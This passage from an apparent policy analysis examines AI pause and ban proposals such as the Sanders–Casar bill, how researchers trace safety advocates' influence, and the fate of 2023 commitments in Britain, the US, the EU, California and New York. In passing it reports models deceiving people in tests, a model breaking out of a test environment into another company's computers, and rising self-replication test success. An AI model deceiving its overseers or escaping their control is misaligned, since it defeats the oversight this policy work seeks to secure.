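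The findings also suggest why voluntary restraint had failed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Each made his support depend on rivals he could not control, which leaves one or more governments to arrange a pause.

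The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objected that a moratorium would slow critical services, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and raise costs for families, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Sanders introduced it. The bill had gone no further by the end of May, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

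On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They released its text on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. The ban would cover any system that meets either of two tests. The first is whether the system can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second compares AI with people, and its wording seems to have changed during September. In the sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad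 range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

The difference matters because a model that matches people at most tasks could be illegal under the summary's definition but legal under the later one. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as AGI, according to Axios. Both definitions compare AI systems with people, so both would cover a very capable system even if its developers had it under perfect control. The British draft, which depends on a system's power to defeat the authorities, would be less likely to cover such a system.

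The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and had set clear rules. That threshold is the same as in the EU's AI Act, where it triggers safety duties, and half the computation that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. The pause could therefore cover training runs that the 2023 letter would have allowed. The smallest computing cluster that companies had to report under Biden's order, running at a third of its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold in

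10^25 / (⅓ × 10^20) = 3 × 10^5 seconds

or about three and a half days.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Miotti and Wasil's cap, October 2023 | Training above 10^24 operations outside one international project | No end date |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and strong public support |
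| Data centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | After Congress passes the required laws |
| ControlAI's British draft, 2026 | Superintelligence and automated AI research | No end date |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026: pause | Advanced AI at 10^25 operations or more | Once the new department has staff and rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026: ban | Superintelligence | No end date |

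Tying the end of the pause to a department's readiness avoids an arbitrary date, but it gives a lot of power to whoever runs the department. A president who disliked the law could rush through weak rules and end the pause in weeks, while one who wanted the pause to last could leave posts unfilled.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would meet most of the sixth demand, for licensing. The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Casar presented this as a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes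 self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If Casar's reading is right, the bill might prohibit many existing models, since researchers have repeatedly found models deceiving people in tests.

Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a business or taking away its right to operate. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

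To help justify their proposal, Sanders and Casar quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused the companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Several AI company employees agreed that legislation was needed. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Associated Press story in Fortune, 2026).

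On paper, the bill deals with several of the objections from 2023. It sets a numerical threshold, where the pause letter had only a comparison with GPT-4, and it gives a department the job of enforcement. Competition is still the difficulty. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct officials to pursue such an agreement, but the domestic pause would start whether or not China agreed.

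President Trump rejected the approach, telling the UN General Assembly in the week of the bill's release that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders urged him to discuss a joint ban with Xi Jinping, whom he was hosting in Washington that week. Some safety advocates also withheld full support. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

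The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. The bill had no number on the day of its release, and it does not appear to have advanced beyond introduction by early December. Two members have proposed a pause and a prohibition in detail, but the United States has adopted neither at any level of the scale. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

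## Tracing decisions back to advocates

Safety advocates did not get the pause in AI development they wanted, but governments did adopt several of their milder proposals, including public testing institutes and reporting rules for large models. Those measures could also have come from many others, including AI companies, civil servants and politicians looking for a cause. Researchers can look for evidence of the advocates' influence in four main ways, each of which can mislead.

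### Process tracing

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step from documents, dates and testimony, then checking whether the record fits one causal explanation better than its rivals. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how much it can prove. A "hoop test" checks for something that must be true if the explanation is true, so failing it rules the explanation out, but passing it proves little. For instance, a briefing paper can have caused a summit only if officials could read it before they decided to hold one. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true, such as a note in which a minister writes that a group's briefing changed her mind. Such evidence nearly settles the matter, but its absence means little because most decisions leave none.

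Most evidence is weaker than a smoking gun, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change an opinion. Suppose a government has set up a testing institute, and a researcher starts with a 0.3 probability that advocates were decisive, meaning that the institute would not exist without them. In the ministry's files she finds a draft memo that repeats an advocacy group's proposal almost word for word. She judges that such a memo had a 60% chance of turning up if advocates were decisive and a 20% chance if they were not, which makes it three times likelier if they were. These numbers are invented, but real ones would work the same way:

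(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

She should now think it slightly more likely than not that advocates were decisive. If she then finds a second draft of the same memo, her estimate should hardly change, because an official who wrote one draft would probably have written the other. Treating the two drafts as independent evidence would wrongly raise the probability to 0.79. Similarly, ten newspaper articles that repeat one investigation are one piece of evidence. The result also depends on the starting estimate, and a sceptic who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.25 after seeing the first draft.

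Process tracing fails when records are missing, as most are for recent AI policy. British cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, and the public cannot request records from Biden's White House until 2030. Even with complete records, a researcher could document every step from a group's memo to a minister's signature and still not know whether someone else would have supplied the same idea a month later.

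### Interviews, copied text and networks

A quicker method is to ask the people involved who mattered. Their answers show whom they credit with influence. In the 1950s the sociologist Floyd Hunter used a version of this method to identify the most powerful people in Atlanta, and critics replied that he had measured only reputations for power. Interviewees also have reasons to slant their answers, since advocates need to impress donors and officials like to present ideas as their own.

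The research organisation RAND gave two rather different accounts of its part in Biden's executive order, which could both be true but each suited its audience. Its head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. After critics accused RAND of writing the order, a spokesperson said Matheny had no role in it.

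Text reuse analysis looks for wording that two documents share. A program lines up the texts, adds points for matching words, subtracts them for gaps and mismatches, and keeps the passages with the highest scores. The political scientist John Wilkerson and two colleagues used this method to trace parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health care law, to earlier bills. A long match is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both writers copied a third source. The method also misses ideas that officials put into their own words.

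Network maps record who paid, employed or advised whom. They can reveal connections that nobody mentioned in an interview, but they don't show what effect those connections had. A map would look the same whether a donor changed a researcher's views or chose a researcher who already held them.

### Britain's taskforce and summit

Ministers announced the British taskforce on advanced AI in mid-March 2023, before the public campaigns and days before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. When they funded it in April, they talked mainly about building national capability and getting public services to use AI. By June its main subject was safety. The letter therefore cannot have led ministers to create the taskforce, though advocates could still have changed its purpose.

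In March 2023 the government was promising light-touch regulation, but by June it was telling journalists that it would take a harder line, as the New Statesman reported at the time. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, attributes this change to Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates, which he thinks led to both the AI Safety Institute and the summit. He argues that politicians then knew they did not understand AI, so the experts who explained it to them could also steer them towards caution. This is plausible, and it would explain why the same approach worked less well once politicians had opinions of their own. But his account is only attributed influence, because he does not identify the meetings or say what Sunak believed before them.

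The best-documented meetings were with company leaders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). He and the two other company heads whom Sunak met that May also signed the extinction statement, so they were advocates as well as executives with products to sell, and records of their access cannot separate the two roles.

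Sunak announced the summit about a week after the extinction statement, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Although the timing fits the idea that the statement caused the summit, officials had probably discussed the summit earlier, because a week is very little time to conceive an international summit and get the American president's support. The statement may have made the summit easier to announce.

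Sunak also had his own motives. Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* gave him credit for attempting global leadership. Castro's *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US* was critical, and said Britain was trying to find a role for itself because its economy was so much smaller than those of the United States, China and the EU. A prime minister with that aim would want a subject that no other leader had claimed. Advocates had just made AI safety prominent, so they may have determined the summit's subject even if Sunak would have held an AI summit anyway.

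Advisers who were worried about advanced AI then joined the government. Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair two months after publishing his essay on AI's dangers. By September its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. These appointments came after the government had turned to safety, so they are better evidence that advocates influenced what the taskforce studied than that advocates caused the change of direction.

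In August two research organisations, CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, issued a briefing paper for British policymakers. In it, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, referred to the summit as already planned, so the paper cannot have caused it. It might have influenced what happened there, but the match is poor:

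- The paper called for developers to report more about their models to regulators. The government obtained voluntary disclosures and a non-binding statement on testing.
- It called for "red lines" to keep autonomous agents out of functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. Summit delegates agreed only to work out which decisions people should never hand over.
- It suggested exploring licensing, registration and liability. Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate.
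- It wanted the summit to include communities that AI had already harmed. The organisers left out most of the civil society groups that came to London.

None of the summary's nine policy recommendations is for a state institute to test models, which is what Sunak set up. Janjeva and colleagues also did not think they were introducing the subject, since they remarked that senior ministers were already "routinely mentioning AI safety".

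Evidence suggests that Sunak himself influenced the wording of the Bletchley Declaration. Thirteen days before the summit opened, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The declaration uses nearly the same phrase. This is close to conclusive evidence that Sunak influenced the other governments, but it does not show who had influenced him.

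### RAND and Biden's executive order

The American record is fuller, because RAND acknowledges making recommendations for Biden's order. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, RAND's Jeff Alstott put six proposals to a Senate subcommittee. A year later, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The table compares the proposals in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) with the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

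| Alstott's proposal | Biden's order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report large clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs |
| Developers must keep models above 10^26 operations secure | Developers above 10^26 operations must report how they secure their models |
| Independent assessors review frontier models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report their own test results; nobody can hold a model back |
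| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No general safe harbour; a new board gives advice on incident response, among other things |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines must know their customers | Officials write a framework that encourages sellers to screen customers |
| Sellers must screen DNA orders above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from sellers that follow the framework |

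The order covers most of the same subjects but adopts none of the proposals in full, so Cruz was roughly right about the topics but wrong about the substance. The order differs most from the proposals on independent assessment, the proposal that would have given officials real power over developers.

The shared figure of 10^26 operations is only weak evidence of RAND's influence. Alstott described it as several times more than any existing system had used, and it is the first power of ten above the estimate for GPT-4. People looking for a threshold that would catch only future models could have chosen it independently. White House staff could also have suggested the figure to RAND.

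Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In a passage that Liberty Nation quotes, an AI researcher told Politico that being the "initial recommender" of key provisions made RAND an "influence operation". The researcher's distinction is useful because proposing a rule may affect whether it exists, whereas helping to draft one that officials have already chosen affects its wording. Liberty Nation, Cruz's letter and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) all rely on Politico's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

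RAND's involvement is therefore documented, and it probably affected the text. One can only infer whether the order would have lacked reporting rules without RAND. In July, before Alstott testified, the White House had already obtained companies' promises on testing, and federal guidance on screening synthetic DNA dated from 2010. Alstott had worked at the White House, and Matheny had held senior posts there until June 2022. Their former colleagues may have known their views well before RAND sent any drafts.

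### Funding and fellowships

Much of the money behind this work came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as one of its main concerns. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, October 2023) found that most of the capital's new AI think tanks had links to the movement.

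Older institutions received more. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The foundation's own records list two gifts to RAND to spend at Matheny's discretion: $5.5 million in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and $10.5 million in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). These add up to the $16 million that Cruz cited. The larger gift came in October 2023, after Alstott's testimony, so it did not pay for the testimony, though RAND may have known that the gift was coming. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later gift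 of $6 million.

The foundation also paid for people to work in government. According to Fortune (2023), Politico reported in October 2023 that the foundation was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge for about ten weeks, then pays them to work at a host organisation for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from present harms. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for them to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

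Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. One fellow had helped run a programme of free Covid-19 tests, and others were studying how to audit AI tools for fairness. These examples are good evidence that not every fellow was lobbying for the safety agenda. But a donor could still influence policy without instructing anyone, if the programme tends to select people who already share the donor's concerns. That influence could outlast the fellowship, because everyone who had completed it stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

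In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who ran the AI Insight Forums. They say that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels". It does demonstrate a channel, but they don't identify anything Heinrich did differently because of Katz. Heinrich had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, and senators interested in AI are the most likely to want an AI fellow. A better test would compare offices with and without fellows, before and after the placements, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

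The Washington Examiner's documents concern Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny recruited from CSET to the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow academics. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan then helped design the 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, publicly defended the policy in 2025. The recruitment and the funding are documented, but the suggestion that the funding explains the policy is an inference, and the article itself warns that such ties do not show donors "dictating" anyone's opinions. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

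### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

For the EU, the order of events is the most useful evidence. The European Commission left general-purpose models out of its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, and that August the Future of Life Institute asked for them to be included. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council proposed leaving such systems alone until someone put them to a regulated use, but in May 2022 the French presidency proposed giving their developers duties. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers formally agreed on a version with some duties, but diplomats had already settled the text in November. ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why member states first decided to cover these systems, although it can explain why the rules became far more detailed in 2023.

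The Future of Life Institute passes the same test, but so do others who noticed the same gap in the draft. Safety advocates were not the only ones making this demand. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and more than 50 other organisations and experts urged legislators to keep general-purpose AI in the Act, largely because of harms it was already causing.

Companies argued against stricter rules. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. Time magazine later obtained the paper through a freedom of information request. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding duties for the models underlying AI systems with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French AI company, had lobbied for lighter rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

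Legislators kept the binding duties but limited the strictest to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a level no European company was known to have reached. Advocates may have kept the rules in the Act while companies narrowed them, but ordinary bargaining between the European Parliament and three large member states could have produced the same result. The available documents show what each side asked for, but their influence on the outcome has to be inferred.

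Text comparison provides one firm link, a phrase on control and alignment that appears in both the Bletchley Declaration and Recital 110 of the EU AI Act. If advocates influenced the declaration, they also indirectly influenced the Act, but only in a passage that creates no duties.

Bengio, a prominent safety advocate, had a more direct role. Bareis and colleagues note that in October 2024 he became chair of one of the working groups drafting the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. He was then helping to decide how companies could comply. The Act was already in force by then, so his appointment can't explain why it contained the duties.

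### Other explanations

ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for the attention that governments paid to AI in 2023. It reached officials everywhere within months, which no advocacy group could have done. But a chatbot's popularity does not explain why officials would write a clause on self-replication or the evasion of human control. African governments encountered ChatGPT too, and their documents contain little about misaligned AI. The comparison is loose, because those countries have no frontier developers to regulate, but it suggests that ChatGPT explains how much attention governments paid to AI better than it explains which risks they focused on.

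Company interests can explain why Britain and the United States relied so heavily on voluntary testing, but they are a poor explanation for the EU's binding duties, which companies tried to remove.

Rivalry with China mostly hurt the safety agenda, as when American officials rejected a pause. It had a similar effect in May 2026, when President Trump withdrew a draft order on frontier models, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies. Under the draft, the government would have asked developers to share models with it for up to 90 days before release. The version he signed in June cut the limit to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Defense One (2026) attributes the withdrawal to industry complaints about overregulation. Companies often warn about China when they complain about regulation,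 so both explanations may refer to the same conversations.

Some officials were worried before any of the campaigns began. Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee on 8 March, two weeks before the date of the pause letter, that AI could help people design advanced biological weapons. The 2016 White House report and Britain's 2021 strategy had raised the possibility of misaligned AI years earlier. This is good evidence that the letter didn't introduce the subject, but weaker evidence that advocates in general didn't. Matheny was close to the effective altruists, and the British strategy cited an article by two prominent safety advocates. If advocates had been persuading officials for a decade, a researcher who looked only at events from 2023 onward would mistake the advocates' influence for the officials' own opinion.

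The second Trump administration is a rough test of whether Biden's advisers and their funders were necessary for government oversight of AI. Trump had revoked Biden's order, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by May 2026 his officials were considering a formal government review of new models. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Trump's June order resembled those in Biden's. More capable models can evidently push even an unsympathetic government towards oversight. But the review might have resembled Britain's, so the advocates of 2023 may have influenced Trump's officials indirectly, through Britain.

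### Accusations of capture

Some critics go further and say that private interests captured public policy, though they disagree about whose interests. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) blames effective altruists and related groups, and says that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with billionaires' money. Castro is more restrained, noting that the Center for AI Safety had received millions from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange, and that the British government invited both the center and the Future of Life Institute to its summit. Cruz suspected the industry instead. He wrote that Biden's order would protect "powerful and established AI companies", and wrongly called Open Philanthropy their charitable arm.

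The two accusations imply different policies. If people trying to prevent extinction had captured a government, they would presumably have obtained licensing or a power to stop training runs, but neither the British nor the US government adopted either in 2023. Established companies seeking protection would have wanted rules that burdened their smaller rivals, but Biden's reporting duty began at 10^26 operations, so it would have reached the largest companies first. Either group could still have had some influence without getting most of what it wanted.

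The effective altruists may also have had more modest aims than their critics supposed. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a post on the movement's forum, cites the campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence. If she is right, their money supported a milder programme of research, testing and reporting, which is much closer to what governments adopted.

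California has the clearest case of advocates writing legislation. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The advocates' role in drafting it is better documented than for any measure adopted in London, Washington or Brussels, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Zwetsloot and Buchanan are right that funding and access do not prove an effect. If they did, Castro's own argument would be suspect, because his think tank belongs to an organisation that takes money from large technology companies. But Stretton's objection does not depend on an effect. Rules on conflicts of interest exist because outsiders can rarely prove what a payment changed, so a legislature can reasonably object to privately funded staff without showing that any of them altered a bill. In December 2023 the House science committee raised a similar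 concern about RAND's possible influence on the federal agency responsible for AI testing standards, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

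## Whether the commitments of 2023 lasted

Governments have repealed some of their 2023 commitments, renamed some, failed to deliver others and turned others into law. The outcomes sometimes varied within the same country.

### Repeal: Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order was the strongest measure of 2023, and it lasted less than 15 months. Officials carried out much of it in that time. On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results. That September the department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report quarterly on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

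When Donald Trump took office, the department had not issued a final version or finished its rule on foreign customers of cloud companies. The reporting duty therefore existed for about a year and, as far as is publicly known, only as a pilot survey.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. Companies could still use the guidance on generative AI that NIST had already published, but in May Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The fourth of the ten demands, for registration and incident reports, went from partly met to unmet at the federal level.

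### Renaming: the two safety institutes

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the law and national security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) treats both changes as signs of a retreat, though he concedes that the British one might be largely a rebranding.

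The British institute said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 it had planned to study AI's effects on society, so this narrowed its scope, but it cut only work on present harms and kept its safety agenda. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. That December it reported that models' success rate on its tests of the skills needed for self-replication had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Britain still meets the second demand, for public research money, arguably better than in 2023.

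The American change was greater. CAISI's new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, which is a trade policy goal. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That description fits misuse better than loss of control. CAISI's best-known early evaluation, published in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on cost, performance, security and censorship.

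Even so, the centre kept the voluntary agreements that its predecessor had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which let government staff test models before release. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly a programme for removing regulation and building data centres, but it also recommended research on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. By then, the institute that the Biden administration had promised in 2023 was a working body that had survived by serving national security, but it still had no power over companies.

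### Non-delivery: the British law

Britain did not promise a law until 2024. In its manifesto, Labour committed to binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not name a bill. Kraus remarks that ministers kept delaying the law while publishing an AI Opportunities Action Plan.

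More than two years after the election there was still no government bill, so legislation remains a commitment on the adoption scale. Britain's testing body is one of the most capable in the world, but the law does not require companies to let it test anything.

### The summits and the G7

The governments at Bletchley Park kept their promises about process. They supported Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, which has now appeared in full twice, and set up a network of national institutes. They also met again, but the subject of the meetings changed.

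The Seoul summit of May 2024 stayed close to the one at Bletchley. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to choose its own thresholds and publish them by the next summit, but some missed that deadline.

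That summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, an opinion piece for Transformer, Whittlestone treats the new name as the best illustration of how far interest had fallen. She quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who told the delegates, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Kraus lists both refusals as evidence of a retreat from safety. That reading is doubtful for Britain, whose government complained that the text did too little about national security and gave too little practical detail on global governance, so it may have refused because it found the statement too weak.

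India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Most of the earlier safety content was gone, and on security the declaration relied on voluntary measures by industry.

Kraus writes that the word "safety" appears "exactly zero times" in the Statement on AI for Prosperity that G7 leaders issued in June 2025. In 2023, the G7 had drawn up a code of conduct that covered tests for self-replication.

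A word count like this is easy to check, but a text can discuss loss of control without using the word "safety". In 2018 the G7's leaders listed safety alongside accountability, liability and bias, and readers would learn very little from a count of one for that document. The count also depends on the subject, since a statement on prosperity is likely to mention safety less. A fairer comparison would cover everything the G7 published on AI in each year.

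Kraus also read the statement and found that the main concerns in it were the strain on power grids and the exclusion of some countries and people from the technology. He found nothing on biological threats or deepfake fraud, and this reading is better evidence than his count of zero. He also traced the group's statements back to 2016 and found them mostly enthusiastic until ChatGPT appeared. On his account, 2023 was the exception, and the G7 returned to its earlier enthusiasm in 2025.

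### Conversion into law: the European Union

Kraus published his article on 11 August 2025. Nine days earlier, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply.

The code of practice explaining how companies can meet those duties came out on 10 July. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four risks in every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under the code, companies must test for loss of control, which the AI Act mentions only in a recital.

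Companies must decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and they may not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. This requirement comes closer to the fifth demand than the Act does. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

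OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. By December it had held that power for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will use it.

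The EU retreated on other AI rules. In early 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on liability for AI. That November it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay did not cover the duties on frontier models. People harmed by ordinary automated decisions must wait longest for protection, so calling the delay a retreat from "AI safety" is unclear without specifying which kind of safety is meant.

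### Conversion into law: California and New York

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely and to get an outside audit every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or crimes committed by a model with little human oversight.

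Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, although small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control" of its developer or user. SB 53 is the first American statute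 to include loss of control in an operative legal definition.

The law mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This reporting partly fills a gap in the EU's Act, which concentrates on models that reach the market. The state law also protects whistleblowers. It does not let officials stop a release, and it does not require an outside audit.

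The reporting rules also have a gap, because loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke out of a test environment and into another company's computers, as happened in the summer of 2026, its developer would not have to report it as loss of control if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report it under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls, and only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

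New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature passed that June would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version drops this ban, but it gives companies less time to report incidents than California does and creates an office to oversee the companies. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it did not yet count as a binding duty on the adoption scale.

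| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 | Systemic risk, with no casualty figure |
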